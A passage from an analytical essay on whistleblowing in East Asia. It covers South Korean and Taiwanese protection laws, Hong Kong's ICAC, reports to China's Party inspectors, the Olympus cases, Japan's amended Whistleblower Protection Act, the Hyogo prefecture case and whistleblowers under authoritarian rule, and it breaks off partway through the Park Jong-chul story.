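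Accounting fraud is the only field with a usable figure. Reports to South Korea's financial authorities rose from 81 in 2019 to 179 in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *After Introduction of Rewards, Accounting Fraud Whistleblowing Doubled* (2025). About 65% of reports came from insiders, which would mean roughly 116 in 2024. About three-quarters of the frauds that the reports uncovered led to severe penalties. The rise began when the authorities started to pay rewards, but the country was also tightening its audit rules, so rewards may not explain the whole rise. Even so, these were external reports about employers, which surveys suggest Korean officials and Japanese accountants find especially hard to make.

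Insiders may also account for a larger share of penalties than of reports. Public-interest reports led to 224.2 billion won in penalties in 2019, of which the competition authority imposed 90.3 billion and the police 43.6 billion. So traffic offences, which made up four-fifths of the reports, probably accounted for no more than about a fifth of the penalties by value. Outsiders can seldom see price-fixing, so much of the evidence behind the larger penalties probably came from people inside the companies.

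Koreans do report wrongdoing to the authorities, so the opponents of the 2001 law were wrong if they meant otherwise. But reports about strangers, such as photographs of their cars, don't test the cultural explanation, which is that people are reluctant to betray colleagues. Insiders report colleagues in hundreds of documented cases a year, but the number who stay silent is unknown.

### What happened to Korean insiders afterwards

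As the law matured, the ACRC decided in favour of protecting reporters more often, in 20 cases between 2011 and 2015 and 123 between 2016 and 2020. 이 cites official figures showing that more than 1,000 people applied for protection between 2011 and 2021. Only about one in seven seem to have obtained a protection order, though the periods don't match exactly and some applicants withdrew or settled.

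Employers don't always obey the ACRC's protection orders. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a South Korean campaign group, examined the ACRC's inspections between May 2019 and April 2021. It found that institutions had not carried out one in three of the protective measures inspected. Only 5 of 31 inspected cases of non-compliance led to a fine. Open Government Partnership, which reports these findings, adds that cases have been taking longer since 2019 and that more applicants have been giving up. South Korea also treats defamation as a crime even when the statement is true, so an accused boss can threaten a whistleblower with prosecution.

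이 analysed the 161 cases in the campaign group's own files, which date from the mid-1990s to 2023. The cases involved accusations against 174 organisations, including 44 in central government, the armed forces or the police, so Koreans were evidently willing to accuse powerful parts of the state. But the people in these cases had asked the group for help, so their cases are likely to be worse than average and can't be used to estimate how often reporting ends badly.

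One of the legal rulings in the thesis concerns Hyundai Motor, whose engineer Kim Gwang-ho reported in 2016 that it was concealing engine defects. Hyundai dismissed him for leaking its secrets, the ACRC ordered it to reinstate him, and he left soon after returning. In 2021 the American road safety regulator awarded him more than $24 million, about twice as much as the ACRC paid in compensation to all public-interest reporters from 2012 to 2024.

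Compensation has averaged 5.7% of the money recovered, far below the current maximum of 30%. 이 sees this as a gap between the law and its practice. Part of the gap comes from the payment scale, which pays a smaller percentage as the sum recovered rises. Until the recent reforms, the scale ran from 20% down to 4%, and several very large cases since 2018 have pulled the average down.

Social harms are harder to reverse by order. The ACRC acknowledged in 2023 that people still see reporters as "traitors", whatever the result of their reports. This supports at least the part of the cultural explanation that concerns disapproval from others. But the low rate of enforcement also gives Korean employees good reason to fear their employers, so the widespread fear of retaliation among South Koreans in the 2020 survey may simply reflect a real risk.

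### Taiwan's late and narrow law

Taiwan had no general law on whistleblowing for almost three decades after its first direct presidential election, though its labour law and other statutes protected people who reported particular offences. Free elections therefore don't quickly or automatically produce general legal protection. The lack of a general law also didn't make the Taiwanese unusually fearful, since in the 2020 survey they were less afraid of retaliation than South Koreans, who had had such a law for nine years.

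Taiwan's legislature passed a whistleblower protection bill in December 2024 after disagreeing over whether to include private companies. It chose a version from the opposition Nationalist Party that covers only government bodies and state-run businesses, the Taipei Times reported. The *Public Interest Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published in full by the Ministry of Justice, took effect on 22 July 2025. It protects civil servants, contractors and the staff of state-owned or government-controlled enterprises who report wrongdoing ranging from bribery and rigged procurement to serious breaches of environmental, food safety and labour law.

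In Taiwan, a whistleblower must have reasonable grounds and sign the report. It may go to a superior, an internal ethics unit, the police, prosecutors, the industry's regulator or the Control Yuan, an independent government watchdog. The recipient must keep the whistleblower's identity secret, and an official who deliberately leaks it faces six months to five years in prison.

Unlike South Korea's Act, the Taiwanese one can protect people who go to the press, and the conditions depend on what they did first:

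- **After official silence.** If the authorities don't confirm within 20 days that they have accepted the case, the whistleblower must remind them and wait another 10 days. The whistleblower may then go to a registered media outlet, an elected representative or a registered public welfare group. The same applies if the authorities don't give the results of an investigation within six months, again with a reminder and a 10-day wait. Protection runs from the date of the original report.
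- **Without trying the authorities.** A media outlet that receives a report directly must forward it to the authorities within 10 days. The whistleblower gets protection only if an investigation finds the report true.
- **After the authorities have found no evidence.** The whistleblower gets protection only if the case later leads to prosecution, punishment or another official sanction.

Someone who goes to the press first risks investigators failing to confirm the story. The rules for state secrets are stricter. A whistleblower with "secret" or "top secret" information must take it to the Supreme Prosecutors Office or the High Prosecutors Office, and the Act does not protect a whistleblower who gives it to a newspaper. Reporting to the proper authority removes all legal liability for disclosing the secret.

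Like the Korean Act, the Taiwanese Act makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that they made a report and then suffered harm. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same step for legitimate reasons. Employees can claim reinstatement and lost pay. If reinstatement is clearly impracticable, those who are not civil servants can instead claim severance and compensation worth 12 months' wages. Rewards must be at least 10% of the fines and assets that the state collects because of the report. Government staff who discover the offence while exercising public authority can't receive a reward.

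The Act has been in force for less than a year and a half, which is too short to compare reporting before and after it. Once more years of data are available, the private companies that the law does not cover could serve as a comparison group. If reporting rose in government and state-run enterprises but not in private companies, the law would be a better explanation than a general change in Taiwanese culture.

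### Hong Kong: giving a name without a vote

Hong Kong created a strong anti-corruption agency without full democracy. In 1973 Peter Godber, a senior British police officer under investigation for unexplained wealth, fled the colony. Public anger led the governor to set up the Independent Commission Against Corruption (ICAC) in February 1974. The ICAC answered directly to the governor, not to the police, whose officers were among its main targets.

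The commission received about 3,200 complaints in its first year. In 1977 police officers protested against its investigations, and some stormed its offices. The governor gave way and granted a partial amnesty for earlier offences, and in 1978 complaints fell to about 1,200. Complaints passed 3,000 a year again in the 1990s. The people and their culture were much the same in 1978 as in 1974, but they had reason to doubt that a complaint would achieve anything, so p in the model of an insider's decision had fallen.

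Over longer periods, the share of complainants who give their names is a better guide to willingness to report than the number of complaints, which depends more directly on how much corruption there is. In Hong Kong, this share rose from about a third in 1974 to roughly seven in ten by the 2000s. People who sign a complaint must trust the recipient to keep their names secret and to act, and this trust grew within one generation in a mostly Chinese society that had never chosen its own leader. Hong Kong still has no general whistleblower law, but an independent agency with a reputation for confidentiality appears to have achieved much of what such a law would aim for.

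Some of the change may have causes other than trust. The commission ran local offices and long publicity campaigns, and people who complain in person or by telephone may find it more natural to give a name than people who write letters. Many complainants were also members of the public, not insiders. Early complaints were mostly about government, but in recent years most have been about the private sector, where the people who know of wrongdoing are more likely to be employees.

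Complaints to Hong Kong's commission fell from about 2,700 in 2018 to about 1,900 in 2020 and have since stayed around 2,000 a year. The decline began before the national security law of June 2020 and continued during the pandemic. People there thus still report bribery to the commission under a much harsher political regime. There are no official counts of disclosures to the press about government wrongdoing, so the records can't show whether such disclosures nearly stopped.

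### Tip-offs to China's Party inspectors

China's rulers ask the public for reports on a scale that no other East Asian government matches. The Communist Party's discipline inspectors accept them by letter, by telephone, online and in person, and received between about 3.2 million and 3.9 million petitions and reports each year from 2018 to 2023. Accusations against particular people or organisations would reach about 1.1 million in 2026 if they continued at the pace of the first nine months.

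Adjusting for population makes the figures easier to compare, but it also shows how much depends on what each agency counts.

| Reports counted | Per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|
| South Korea, public-interest reports to all bodies, 2019 | 5,400 |
| The same, without traffic and disability access | 570 |
| South Korea, corruption and public-interest reports to the ACRC, 2023 | 19 |
| Hong Kong, complaints to the ICAC, 1974 | 74 |
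| Hong Kong, complaints to the ICAC, early 2020s | 27 |
| China, accusations to Party inspectors, 2026 pace | 80 |

China's rate is about four times the ACRC's and three times Hong Kong's today, but these rates don't show where people are most willing to report corruption. A country with more corruption has more to report. The Chinese total also covers inspectors at every level of government across the country, while the ACRC is one of hundreds of bodies that take reports in South Korea. The inspectors count each communication separately, so a villager who writes ten letters may appear in the total ten times.

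Still, people in China make a million accusations a year, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Confucian culture or fear of the state keeps them silent in general. Many of the accusations must concern local officials with real power over their accusers. The central leadership wants this information because it has few other ways to learn what distant subordinates are doing. South Korea's figures for 2014 are similar in that respect, since the government asked people to report unsafe food and they did.

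The share of people who give their names is a good indicator of trust in Hong Kong, but it would be a weaker one in China. Since 2020 the Party's rules have given signed accusations priority and promised a reply to the people who make them. Some people may sign because they trust the inspectors, and others because an unsigned letter is likely to be handled last.

The published totals mix reports from insiders with reports from citizens, and they don't separate reports about a colleague's bribes from reports about a policy that superiors ordered. Most importantly, they include only what people were willing to tell the Party. An insider who knew that the leadership was secretly breaking an international agreement would gain nothing by telling the Party's inspectors, and if the insider told a foreign government, the Chinese authorities would record the disclosure as a crime.

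## The Olympus cases and Japan's whistleblower law

Official totals don't show why a particular person reports wrongdoing or how they suffer for it. Two insiders challenged Olympus, a Japanese maker of cameras and medical endoscopes. Masaharu Hamada, a salesman, used the company's internal hotline in 2007. Michael Woodford, its British chief executive, questioned suspicious payments in 2011 and took his evidence to the press. The two cases concerned different wrongdoing and ended very differently, though people sometimes confuse them.

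### Masaharu Hamada

Hamada joined Olympus in 1985 and worked in international sales. In 2007 he learned that his superior was recruiting an engineer from a steel company that did business with Olympus. The engineer knew his employer's technical secrets, and the steel company had complained about losing its best people. Hamada raised the matter with his bosses and then, in June, with the compliance office, which ran the hotline. According to AFP's *Olympus loses case against pre-scandal whistleblower* (2012), the office told his boss and the personnel department that he had reported it.

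Olympus then moved Hamada three times, to jobs he knew nothing about, and made him study manuals for new recruits. In *Case closed* (2016), an interview in BCCJ Acumen, the magazine of the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan, he said he had sat at a desk for five years with no staff and no work. Board members ignored his requests for help and the union criticised him. Former colleagues kept their distance, although friends from college encouraged him. Olympus kept promoting the man responsible for the recruitment until he became an executive director.

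Hamada sued in 2008 and lost in the first court. In 2011 the Tokyo High Court found that Olympus had abused its authority over personnel and ordered it to pay him 2.2 million yen (about $28,000) of the 10 million he had asked for. The Supreme Court rejected the company's appeal in June 2012, which Fox News described as the court's first ruling in favour of a whistleblower. But Olympus refused to comply, AP reported, so Hamada sued again. The two sides settled in February 2016 for 11 million yen (about $100,000) and a promise to end the harassment. He returned as a team leader, the rank he had held ten years earlier, with no prospect of another promotion.

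### Michael Woodford and the hidden losses

Woodford had worked for Olympus for 30 years and run its European business before he became the group's first non-Japanese president in 2011. That summer the Japanese business magazine *FACTA* asked why Olympus had spent close to 70 billion yen on three small companies. Woodford looked into the deals and found that Olympus had used about $1 billion in acquisition payments to cover up old investment losses. He asked the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers to examine the payments and called on board members to resign. The board dismissed him on 14 October, two weeks after making him chief executive, and cited differences over management.

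Woodford went to the *Financial Times* and Britain's Serious Fraud Office. Olympus at first denied misconduct and blamed its "foreign boss" for the fall in its share price, but on 8 November it admitted improper accounting. It had hidden losses of 117.7 billion yen ($1.5 billion) dating back to the 1990s. Three former executives received suspended prison sentences in 2013.

Woodford tried to win back his job through a shareholder vote but gave up in January 2012, when the main Japanese shareholders would not commit to backing him. The law professor Luke Nottage, in the University of Sydney's *The Olympus scandal and corporate governance in Japan*, notes that the three outside directors on the 15-member board had done nothing to help. Woodford then claimed unfair dismissal before an employment tribunal in London, and Olympus settled for about £10 million. The tribunal had not yet decided whether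 British whistleblower law covered a job in Japan, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Olympus payout misses chance to establish whistleblower precedent*.

Woodford's settlement was worth about 1.2 billion yen, roughly 90 times what Hamada received from his two lawsuits. Much of the gap must reflect the difference between a chief executive's pay and a salesman's. But Woodford could also take his claim to another country's tribunal and pursue a career outside Japan, while Hamada depended on Japanese courts and on the company he was suing.

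### The insider who told *FACTA*

Woodford did not discover the fraud on his own. Prusa (2016), in *Corporate Scandal In Japan And The Case Study Of Olympus*, traces the *FACTA* article to another insider, who told the journalist Yoshimasa Yamaguchi about gossip that had circulated at Olympus for years. Prusa does not give the insider's name or nationality, but Yamaguchi has described his source as a friend who worked at the company, so the source was very probably Japanese.

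If so, a Japanese employee disclosed the wrongdoing to the press before Woodford knew about it, and the common reading of the scandal, that only a foreigner would have spoken, is wrong. The cultural explanation treats this kind of report as the least likely. Woodford also had Japanese supporters after he went public, including Koji Miyata, a former Olympus board member who started an online petition for him.

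A foreigner did make the story hard to ignore, as the common reading holds. Other Japanese magazines had turned it down because prosecutors had not acted and the magazines feared a lawsuit. After *FACTA* published it, most of the Japanese press ignored it. Prusa recounts that even after Woodford's dismissal, the leading business daily stayed quiet for a week and then treated him as a troublemaker. The public broadcaster interviewed him but cut every mention of *FACTA*. The large newspapers covered the scandal only after British and American papers had.

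An Olympus employee therefore had reason to doubt that talking to a journalist would achieve anything, even though Japan's press was legally free. In the model of an insider's decision, p was low because editors were cautious, and Woodford raised it with documents, his senior position and his access to foreign reporters. Still, a small magazine could publish the accusation and survive. Under a government that licensed and censored magazines, a story that embarrassed its leaders might not have been published.

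Like *FACTA*'s source, insiders at other Japanese companies have exposed wrongdoing. In 2000 an employee of Mitsubishi Motors revealed that the company had concealed dangerous defects. Kiroku Akahane, a sales executive at the meat processor Meat Hope, later revealed that the company was falsely labelling its products. Prusa notes that by 2008 a *New York Times* correspondent could describe it as routine for employees to expose several scandals a year.

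Several of the people who exposed wrongdoing at Japanese companies were only loosely attached to them. A foreign subcontractor revealed falsified nuclear safety reports in 2002, an employee of a subsidiary reported the chairman of Daio Paper in 2011, and engineers at Nissan uncovered false fuel economy data from Mitsubishi, its joint-venture partner, in 2016. Such people betray fewer close colleagues and depend less on the accused managers for promotion, so both loyalty and self-interest could explain the pattern.

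### Loyalty, careers and a weak law

Group loyalty explains Hamada's treatment better than it explains his decision to report. He told BCCJ Acumen that he loved Olympus and thought he had to speak up, and even after the Supreme Court ruling he wanted to join the company's compliance division. His loyalty gave him a reason to report internally. His colleagues and the union may have shunned him because they saw him as disloyal, but they may also have feared similar treatment.

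Lifetime employment explains details of the case that loyalty does not. Japanese law makes it difficult for large companies to dismiss permanent staff, but companies can punish employees by giving them nothing to do, which the Japanese call "sitting by the window". Hamada was in his mid-forties when he reported, an age at which few comparable companies would have hired him. Leaving would have damaged his career, but staying meant years of isolation.

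If lifetime employment keeps people silent, silence should be most common among mid-career permanent employees at large companies, and less common among people who have good outside offers or are close to retirement. The South Korean city officials surveyed by Park and colleagues fit this prediction only in part, because their willingness to report externally fell steadily with length of service and did not rise near retirement. A more precise test would follow Japanese employees who change jobs. Their upbringing stays the same, so if they became more willing to report after moving to an industry with plenty of vacancies, that would suggest the labour market explains the change.

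The law was also weak. Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act had been in force for a year when the compliance office leaked Hamada's name, but it set no penalty for retaliation. Even after losing in the Supreme Court, Olympus initially had to pay only 2.2 million yen. But the state did not threaten Hamada. Its courts ruled for him, he kept his salary, and he could criticise his employer in the newspapers without fear of arrest. His experience shows how much an employer can retaliate in a democracy, but it offers little evidence of how authoritarian states deter whistleblowers.

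We cannot tell from the two Olympus cases which of these influences was strongest. Woodford differed from Hamada in nationality, but also in rank, wealth, access to evidence and the size of the wrongdoing he reported. To attribute the difference in their behaviour to culture, we would need to compare Woodford with a Japanese chief executive who found the same payments and kept quiet. Woodford's predecessors come closest, but some of them had taken part in the fraud and would have been reporting themselves.

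### Why cover-ups last for decades

Daisuke Asaoka, a professor of corporate governance who describes the large firm as a collectivist community, examined a series of Japanese scandals alongside psychological research on obedience and loyalty. In the main cases he reviewed, insiders had not used the official hotlines because they feared that the company would identify them and that the whistleblower law would not protect them in practice.

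Those who did report often achieved little. Toray, a maker of textiles and industrial materials, disclosed a subsidiary's data falsification only after someone had posted the allegation online. For a year, Mitsubishi Materials ignored a report about a subsidiary's false data. Nissan let unqualified employees certify finished cars for nearly four decades, and Kobe Steel falsified data for about five decades.

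Asaoka offers several reasons for such long silences. Employees who gain nothing personally can tell themselves that they are acting for the firm. Someone who inherits a dishonest practice has to accuse their predecessors to correct it, and many experience this as betrayal. Asaoka also distinguishes between failing to report real misconduct and reporting something that turns out to be innocent. A company might reasonably discourage the second error, but Japanese companies have also punished people whose reports were true. He calls this implicit punishment because it consists of transfers and ostracism that no rule prescribes.

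Following the political thinker Masao Maruyama, Asaoka argues that loyalty and rebellion have long existed side by side in Japanese organisations. A person who exposes a fraud damages the company at first but may save it later, so an employee who seems rebellious can be the more loyal one. Asaoka also cites experiments in which people gave up money to punish unfairness. He expects the internet and more independent directors to weaken the pressure to conform.

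As Asaoka acknowledges, researchers ran many of these experiments outside Japan. In one, most participants obeyed an unethical request from an authority figure, although they could have reported it. Such results make silence at Kobe Steel easier to understand, but they weaken the claim that it needs a specifically Japanese explanation. In New York, employees of the financier Bernard Madoff helped keep his fraud hidden for well over a decade.

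### The insiders who leave no case

No study of scandals includes an employee who noticed false data, said nothing and retired. Cases can therefore show that Japanese insiders sometimes report wrongdoing, but not how often others stay silent.

The number of cases also depends on how many people know about each fraud. Suppose each insider has a 2% chance of reporting and decides independently. If 10 people know of a fraud, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. If 40 people know, it is 55%. The larger group is about three times as likely to produce a whistleblower, although its members are just as reluctant to report.

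The length of a cover-up gives a rough idea of how reluctant insiders were to report it. If 10 insiders knew of a fraud at any one time and it stayed hidden for 20 years, they went 200 person-years without exposing it. If each insider had about a 0.35% chance of reporting it each year, the fraud would have an even chance of staying hidden that long. The 0.35% figure probably exaggerates reluctance in general, because frauds exposed in their first year rarely become famous. It also assumes that insiders decide independently, but seeing nine colleagues keep quiet may lead an employee to do the same.

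### Why employees say they would stay silent

Surveys can reach some of the people whom case histories miss. Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency, which oversees the Act, published a survey of 10,000 workers in February 2024. The agency's review panel used it to argue for stronger legislation in *公益通報者保護制度検討会報告書* (2024). The survey asked people to imagine seeing a serious breach of the law at work. Among those who would definitely not report it, 50.6% said they did not know whom to tell. This was also the most common reason among those who would probably not, at 31.7%.

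Of the people who were willing to report, 62.6% would want to stay anonymous. When asked why, 57.4% of this group mentioned unfavourable treatment such as a bad transfer, and 44.1% feared that their boss would learn their name even if the hotline itself was trustworthy. Hamada was transferred after his boss learned that he had used the Olympus hotline.

Not knowing whom to tell is an obstacle separate from Confucian norms and fear of the state, and a company can correct it at little expense. Among workers who knew their employer's reporting system well, 53.7% said they would report wrongdoing and 18.3% had reported something. Among those who did not know the system, 9.2% said they would report and 1.8% had done so. Knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because people who have made a report learn how the system works, and people who don't intend to report have little reason to find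 out.

In an earlier online survey, conducted in October 2010, 65.2% of workers did not know of the Act, which had been in force for more than four years. About 56% said they would report a breach of the law, at least in principle, and 44% said they would not, according to the Consumer Affairs Agency's *公益通報者保護制度に関する実態について* (2011). This majority suggests that Japanese society does not regard all reporting as treachery, although people are usually less likely to act than they say they are.

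Companies have created more reporting channels since then. In the agency's latest survey, 91.5% of companies with more than 300 employees had an internal reporting system, up from 82% in 2016. But 30% of all companies with a system had received no reports in a year. *民間事業者の内部通報対応* (2024) records that only about a third of the companies surveyed replied. Companies with good systems had more reason to reply, so the true figures may be worse.

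According to the review panel, 59% of companies with a reporting system named internal reports as a way they discover wrongdoing, and that share had risen to 76.8% by the latest survey. Whistleblower Network News gives the 59% as whistleblowers' share of exposed wrongdoing, an error that is corrected in the same research. The survey shows that many companies find internal reports useful, but not how much wrongdoing insiders expose.

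### How Japan repaired its law

Parliament passed the Whistleblower Protection Act in 2004, after a series of scandals over mislabelled food and concealed defects, and it came into force in April 2006. The Act barred employers from dismissing or otherwise mistreating an employee for a protected report, but the employee had to sue and prove the employer's motive. Parliament has since strengthened the Act twice.

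| | From April 2006 | From June 2022 | From December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People protected** | Employees | Also company officers and people who left within the past year | Also freelancers |
| **Employers' duties** | Voluntary guidelines | Those with more than 300 employees must run a reporting system, and its staff must keep reporters' identities secret | No employer may try to identify a reporter, or obstruct reporting, without good reason |
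| **Penalty for retaliation** | None | None | For dismissal or discipline, up to six months in prison or a fine of 300,000 yen (about $2,000), and up to 30 million yen (about $200,000) for a company |
| **Proof of motive** | Employee must prove it | Employee must prove it | The law presumes retaliation if dismissal or discipline follows within a year |

The latest changes took effect on 1 December 2026, as J-CAST News (2026) confirmed in *告発文書が今届いたら、斎藤元彦知事は通報者を探すのか*. Parliament had passed them in June 2025, and a cabinet order in December 2025 set the date, as 渡邉 (2026) explains in *改正公益通報者保護法の指針・指針解説を踏まえた実務対応*. The changes are only days old, so no one can yet tell whether they increase reporting.

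Protection under Japan's Whistleblower Protection Act depends on where the report goes, according to the Cabinet Office (内閣府) outline *公益通報者保護法（平成16年法律第122号）の概要* (2026). The Act covers offences under about 500 statutes.

- **To the employer.** The insider only has to think that an offence has occurred or is about to occur.
- **To a government agency.** The insider needs reasonable grounds, such as having seen the offence or holding evidence of it. Since 2022 a signed statement explaining the suspicion has been enough instead.
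- **To the press or a similar body.** The insider needs reasonable grounds and a further reason for going outside, for example that an internal report would probably lead to retaliation. Since 2022, it has also been enough to have good reason to believe that the employer would leak the reporter's identity.

These conditions favour internal reports, as Confucian norms would, but legislatures elsewhere have also put more conditions on reports to the press. The insider who told Yamaguchi about gossip at Olympus might have struggled to show reasonable grounds, so the Act might not have given that person the protection that anonymity did.

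The new penalties would not clearly have helped Hamada either. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Whistleblower Protection Act (summary)*, an official English outline, the penalties and the presumption apply only to dismissal and disciplinary action. Transferring someone in retaliation remains unlawful, but the employee still has to prove the motive. The Act remains weakest against such transfers, the form of retaliation best suited to lifetime employment, because large Japanese companies move staff regularly and a manager can easily pass off a punitive transfer as routine.

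The maximum fine for a company is also small: 30 million yen, or about one four-thousandth of the losses that Olympus hid. Individual managers may fear prison more, because they would have to serve the sentence themselves.

The review panel left other gaps. It wanted a ban on searching for the reporter but no criminal penalty, partly because a penalty might deter investigators from asking legitimate questions. It postponed deciding whether insiders may take documents as evidence. Japanese courts have often treated taking documents as a breach of workplace rules, though they have sometimes cancelled the punishment. The Act also doesn't offer rewards, which a United Nations working group had suggested to Japan in 2024. South Korea's law does offer them, and its presumption of retaliation lasts twice as long as Japan's.

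The panel reasoned that criminal acts do not deserve protection as official secrets, so a public employee who properly reports one does not break the ordinary duty of confidentiality. But it also recorded the view that some national security information might have to stay secret even if it reveals a crime. A separate 2013 law sets prison terms for leaking specially designated secrets. So even in a democracy, an official with evidence of a secret military programme has much less certain protection than an employee who reports mislabelled meat.

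### The Hyogo official

A later case, in the western prefecture of Hyogo, involved an elected government rather than a company. In March 2024 a senior prefectural official anonymously sent journalists, politicians and others a document accusing the governor, Motohiko Saito, of bullying staff and other misconduct. The official was about to retire and had no promotions left to lose, which fits the argument about careers.

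The prefecture searched for the author and identified him. It removed him from his post and cancelled his retirement, which meant it could still discipline him. Saito told reporters that the document was full of lies. In April the official also used the prefecture's internal reporting channel, but in May he was suspended for three months. He died in July, apparently by suicide.

The prefectural assembly then unanimously passed a no-confidence vote, and Saito lost office in September. Voters re-elected him in November. In March 2025 a third-party committee set up by the prefecture found that the search for the author had broken the Act, and that the punishment was "illegal and void" insofar as it was for circulating the document. The committee was not a court, and Saito still insists that the prefecture acted properly. The Kobe Shimbun's *斎藤知事が「通報者探索」の違法性否定* (2026) reports that when he again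 denied in June 2026 that the search had been illegal, Liberal Democrats in the assembly dropped their plan to vote for a bill cutting his pay and asked for more time.

The case fits poorly with a simple version of the regime explanation. Hyogo had a free press, an opposition and elections, and its government still tracked down and punished someone who accused its leader. These institutions let the public learn what had happened and briefly removed the governor, but they did not protect the official in time. A majority of voters can also re-elect a leader whatever a legal committee later decides about one employee. A law that prevents retaliation early matters more to an insider than the chance to vote against the person responsible.

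The amended Act deals more directly with such a case. 前川 (2026) writes in *改正公益通報者保護法12月施行 内部告発者、懲戒なら刑事罰 特定禁止、外部通報も保護* that searching for a report's author, involving the head of the organisation in the inquiry and punishing the author in retaliation could now be clear breaches or offences. The national government says it did not draft the changes in response to Hyogo, but lawyers at 大江橋法律事務所 (2025) list the case, along with the used-car dealer BigMotor's poor handling of internal reports, among those that drew attention to the old law's problems.

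One dispute in Hyogo was whether an employer's duties covered reports sent to the press, such as the official's first report. Saito had suggested that they might cover only internal reports. The revised rules make clear that employers with more than 300 staff must also respond properly to reports made to agencies and the media (共同通信社, *「特集」改正公益通報者保護法12月施行 見落とされがちな大きな変化*, 2026).

In the new law's first days, Hyogo gave little sign of how it would apply the law. J-CAST News reported that on 2 December 2026 a journalist repeatedly asked Saito whether the prefecture would search for the author if the same document arrived now. He replied that it would respond appropriately, in line with the law and its own guidelines, but he would not say whether that included a search. Two days later, four assembly groups questioned the prefecture on matters including the amended Act (岡西, 長谷部 and 門田, 2026, *財政再建や公益通報者保護法への対応問う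 兵庫県議会で4会派が代表質問*).

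## Insiders who exposed state wrongdoing under authoritarian rule

The Hyogo official accused an elected governor in a country where newspapers could print the accusation and voters could act on it. Insiders in Taiwan and South Korea could not count on either until the late 1980s, and insiders in China still cannot. Several people in these places exposed serious state secrets anyway, so inherited loyalty and fear of the state were not together enough to silence everyone.

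### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme

Taiwan began working towards a nuclear bomb after China tested one in 1964. In 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them, and for the next two decades it told other governments that its nuclear research was peaceful. Its leaders wanted the ability to build a bomb within a few months, too quickly for China or the United States to stop them, rather than a stockpile. Of all the cases in East Asia, this one comes closest to a state secretly breaking an international agreement, though lawyers could argue about when such preparations break the treaty.

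According to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi joined Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme as an army captain in 1967, trained in the United States and returned in 1977 to lead the work on computer codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He became deputy director of the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which did weapons work behind a civilian front. Chang said that the students Taiwan sent abroad all knew what their training was for and were excited about it. In Near and Miceli's terms, they had not reached the first decision, which is whether the activity is wrong.

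Chang became a regular CIA informant in 1984, about 15 years after the agency first contacted him. In 1969 or 1970 a man telephoned him in Tennessee, said he was from a company interested in nuclear power, and offered him lunch. Chang declined, and learned only years later that the caller worked for the CIA. When the agency approached him again in 1980, he agreed to talk and took a lie-detector test to show that he was not a double agent. For four years from 1984, he met a case officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei, where the CIA asked him to confirm intelligence, describe new projects and photograph documents.

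Chang has given several reasons. He believed the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping's warning that China would use force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 hardened his opposition to the programme. He told a video conference covered by Taipei Times (2017) that he also feared "ambitious politicians" would use the bomb. But in BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, he said the most important reason was that the Americans went to great lengths to assure him of his safety. In the model of an insider's decision, the CIA lowered q, the probability of punishment. Chang gave these explanations decades later, when he had reason to present himself well, so the one about his own safety is perhaps the easiest to believe because it is the least flattering.

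Chang was still not safe in Taiwan after martial law ended in July 1987. American officials thought his information was so specific that Taiwanese intelligence could identify him from it. On 8 January 1988 his wife, Betty, took their three children to Tokyo for what she thought was a holiday. The next day Chang flew to the United States on a false passport from the CIA, which he needed because military officials could not leave Taiwan without permission. Betty learned he was a spy when a stranger in Tokyo handed her a letter from him.

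President Chiang Ching-kuo died a few days later, and the United States pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. Taiwan gave in within a month. American specialists dismantled a plutonium separation plant and supervised the removal of heavy water and irradiated fuel. According to the BBC, Taiwan had been a year or two from completing a bomb.

The disclosure worked because Taiwan depended on the country that received it. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, notes this dependence and adds that members of Taiwan's elite other than Chang also passed on important nuclear intelligence. In 1967 the physicist Wu Ta-you had tried the method that Confucian tradition honours, advising President Chiang Kai-shek against the original plan. The government went ahead in a different form.

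Taiwan issued a warrant for Chang's arrest. Under martial law, which was in force for most of his time as an informant, a military court could have sentenced a spy to death. *The World* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported that newspapers in Taipei alleged he had fled with blueprints. Chang told the BBC that he took no documents, because the Americans already had the evidence and needed someone to corroborate it. The warrant expired in 2000, but he has never gone back, and he did not see his parents again before they died.

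Many Taiwanese still condemn Chang. Wang Ting-yu, a legislator whose party officially opposes nuclear weapons, told the BBC that betraying one's country "cannot be forgiven". Alexander Huang, who teaches strategic studies, told Cheung that Chang is a traitor because the weapons would have strengthened Taiwan's hand in dealing with Beijing. Su Tzu-yun, an analyst at a defence research institute, thinks Taiwan lost little, because precision missiles can serve many of the same purposes. Others praise Chang for preventing a nuclear war. Chang says he acted for the good of the people of Taiwan and betrayed nobody.

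A case from Israel, a democracy with no Confucian inheritance, suggests that this hostility does not stem from Confucian loyalty. Mordechai Vanunu, a nuclear technician, gave his country's secrets to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him, a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, and many Israelis regard him as a traitor. Chang's kind of disclosure also remains unlawful in democratic Taiwan, where the whistleblower law of 2025 would not protect a colonel who took state secrets to a foreign government.

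### The death of Park Jong-chul

On 14 January 1987, police in Seoul killed a 21-year-old student, Park Jong-chul, by holding his head under water while questioning him. They told reporters that he had collapsed after an officer banged on a desk. The doctor they had called in to revive him publicly contradicted this, and relatives described wounds on the body. Faced with these accusations, the government admitted the torture, according to TIME's *South Korea*. President Chun Doo-hwan dismissed the national police chief and the home affairs minister, and prosecutors charged two officers.

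The admission left out that more than two officers had taken part and that senior policemen had offered the pair money to take the blame. The two were in Yeongdeungpo Detention Center, where the head of security, Ahn Yu, learned about the arrangement. He told Lee Bu-young, a former journalist imprisoned there for his political activities. Lee wrote an account, and a guard named Han Jae-dong smuggled it out. A former guard passed it to an activist in hiding, who got it to Catholic priests.

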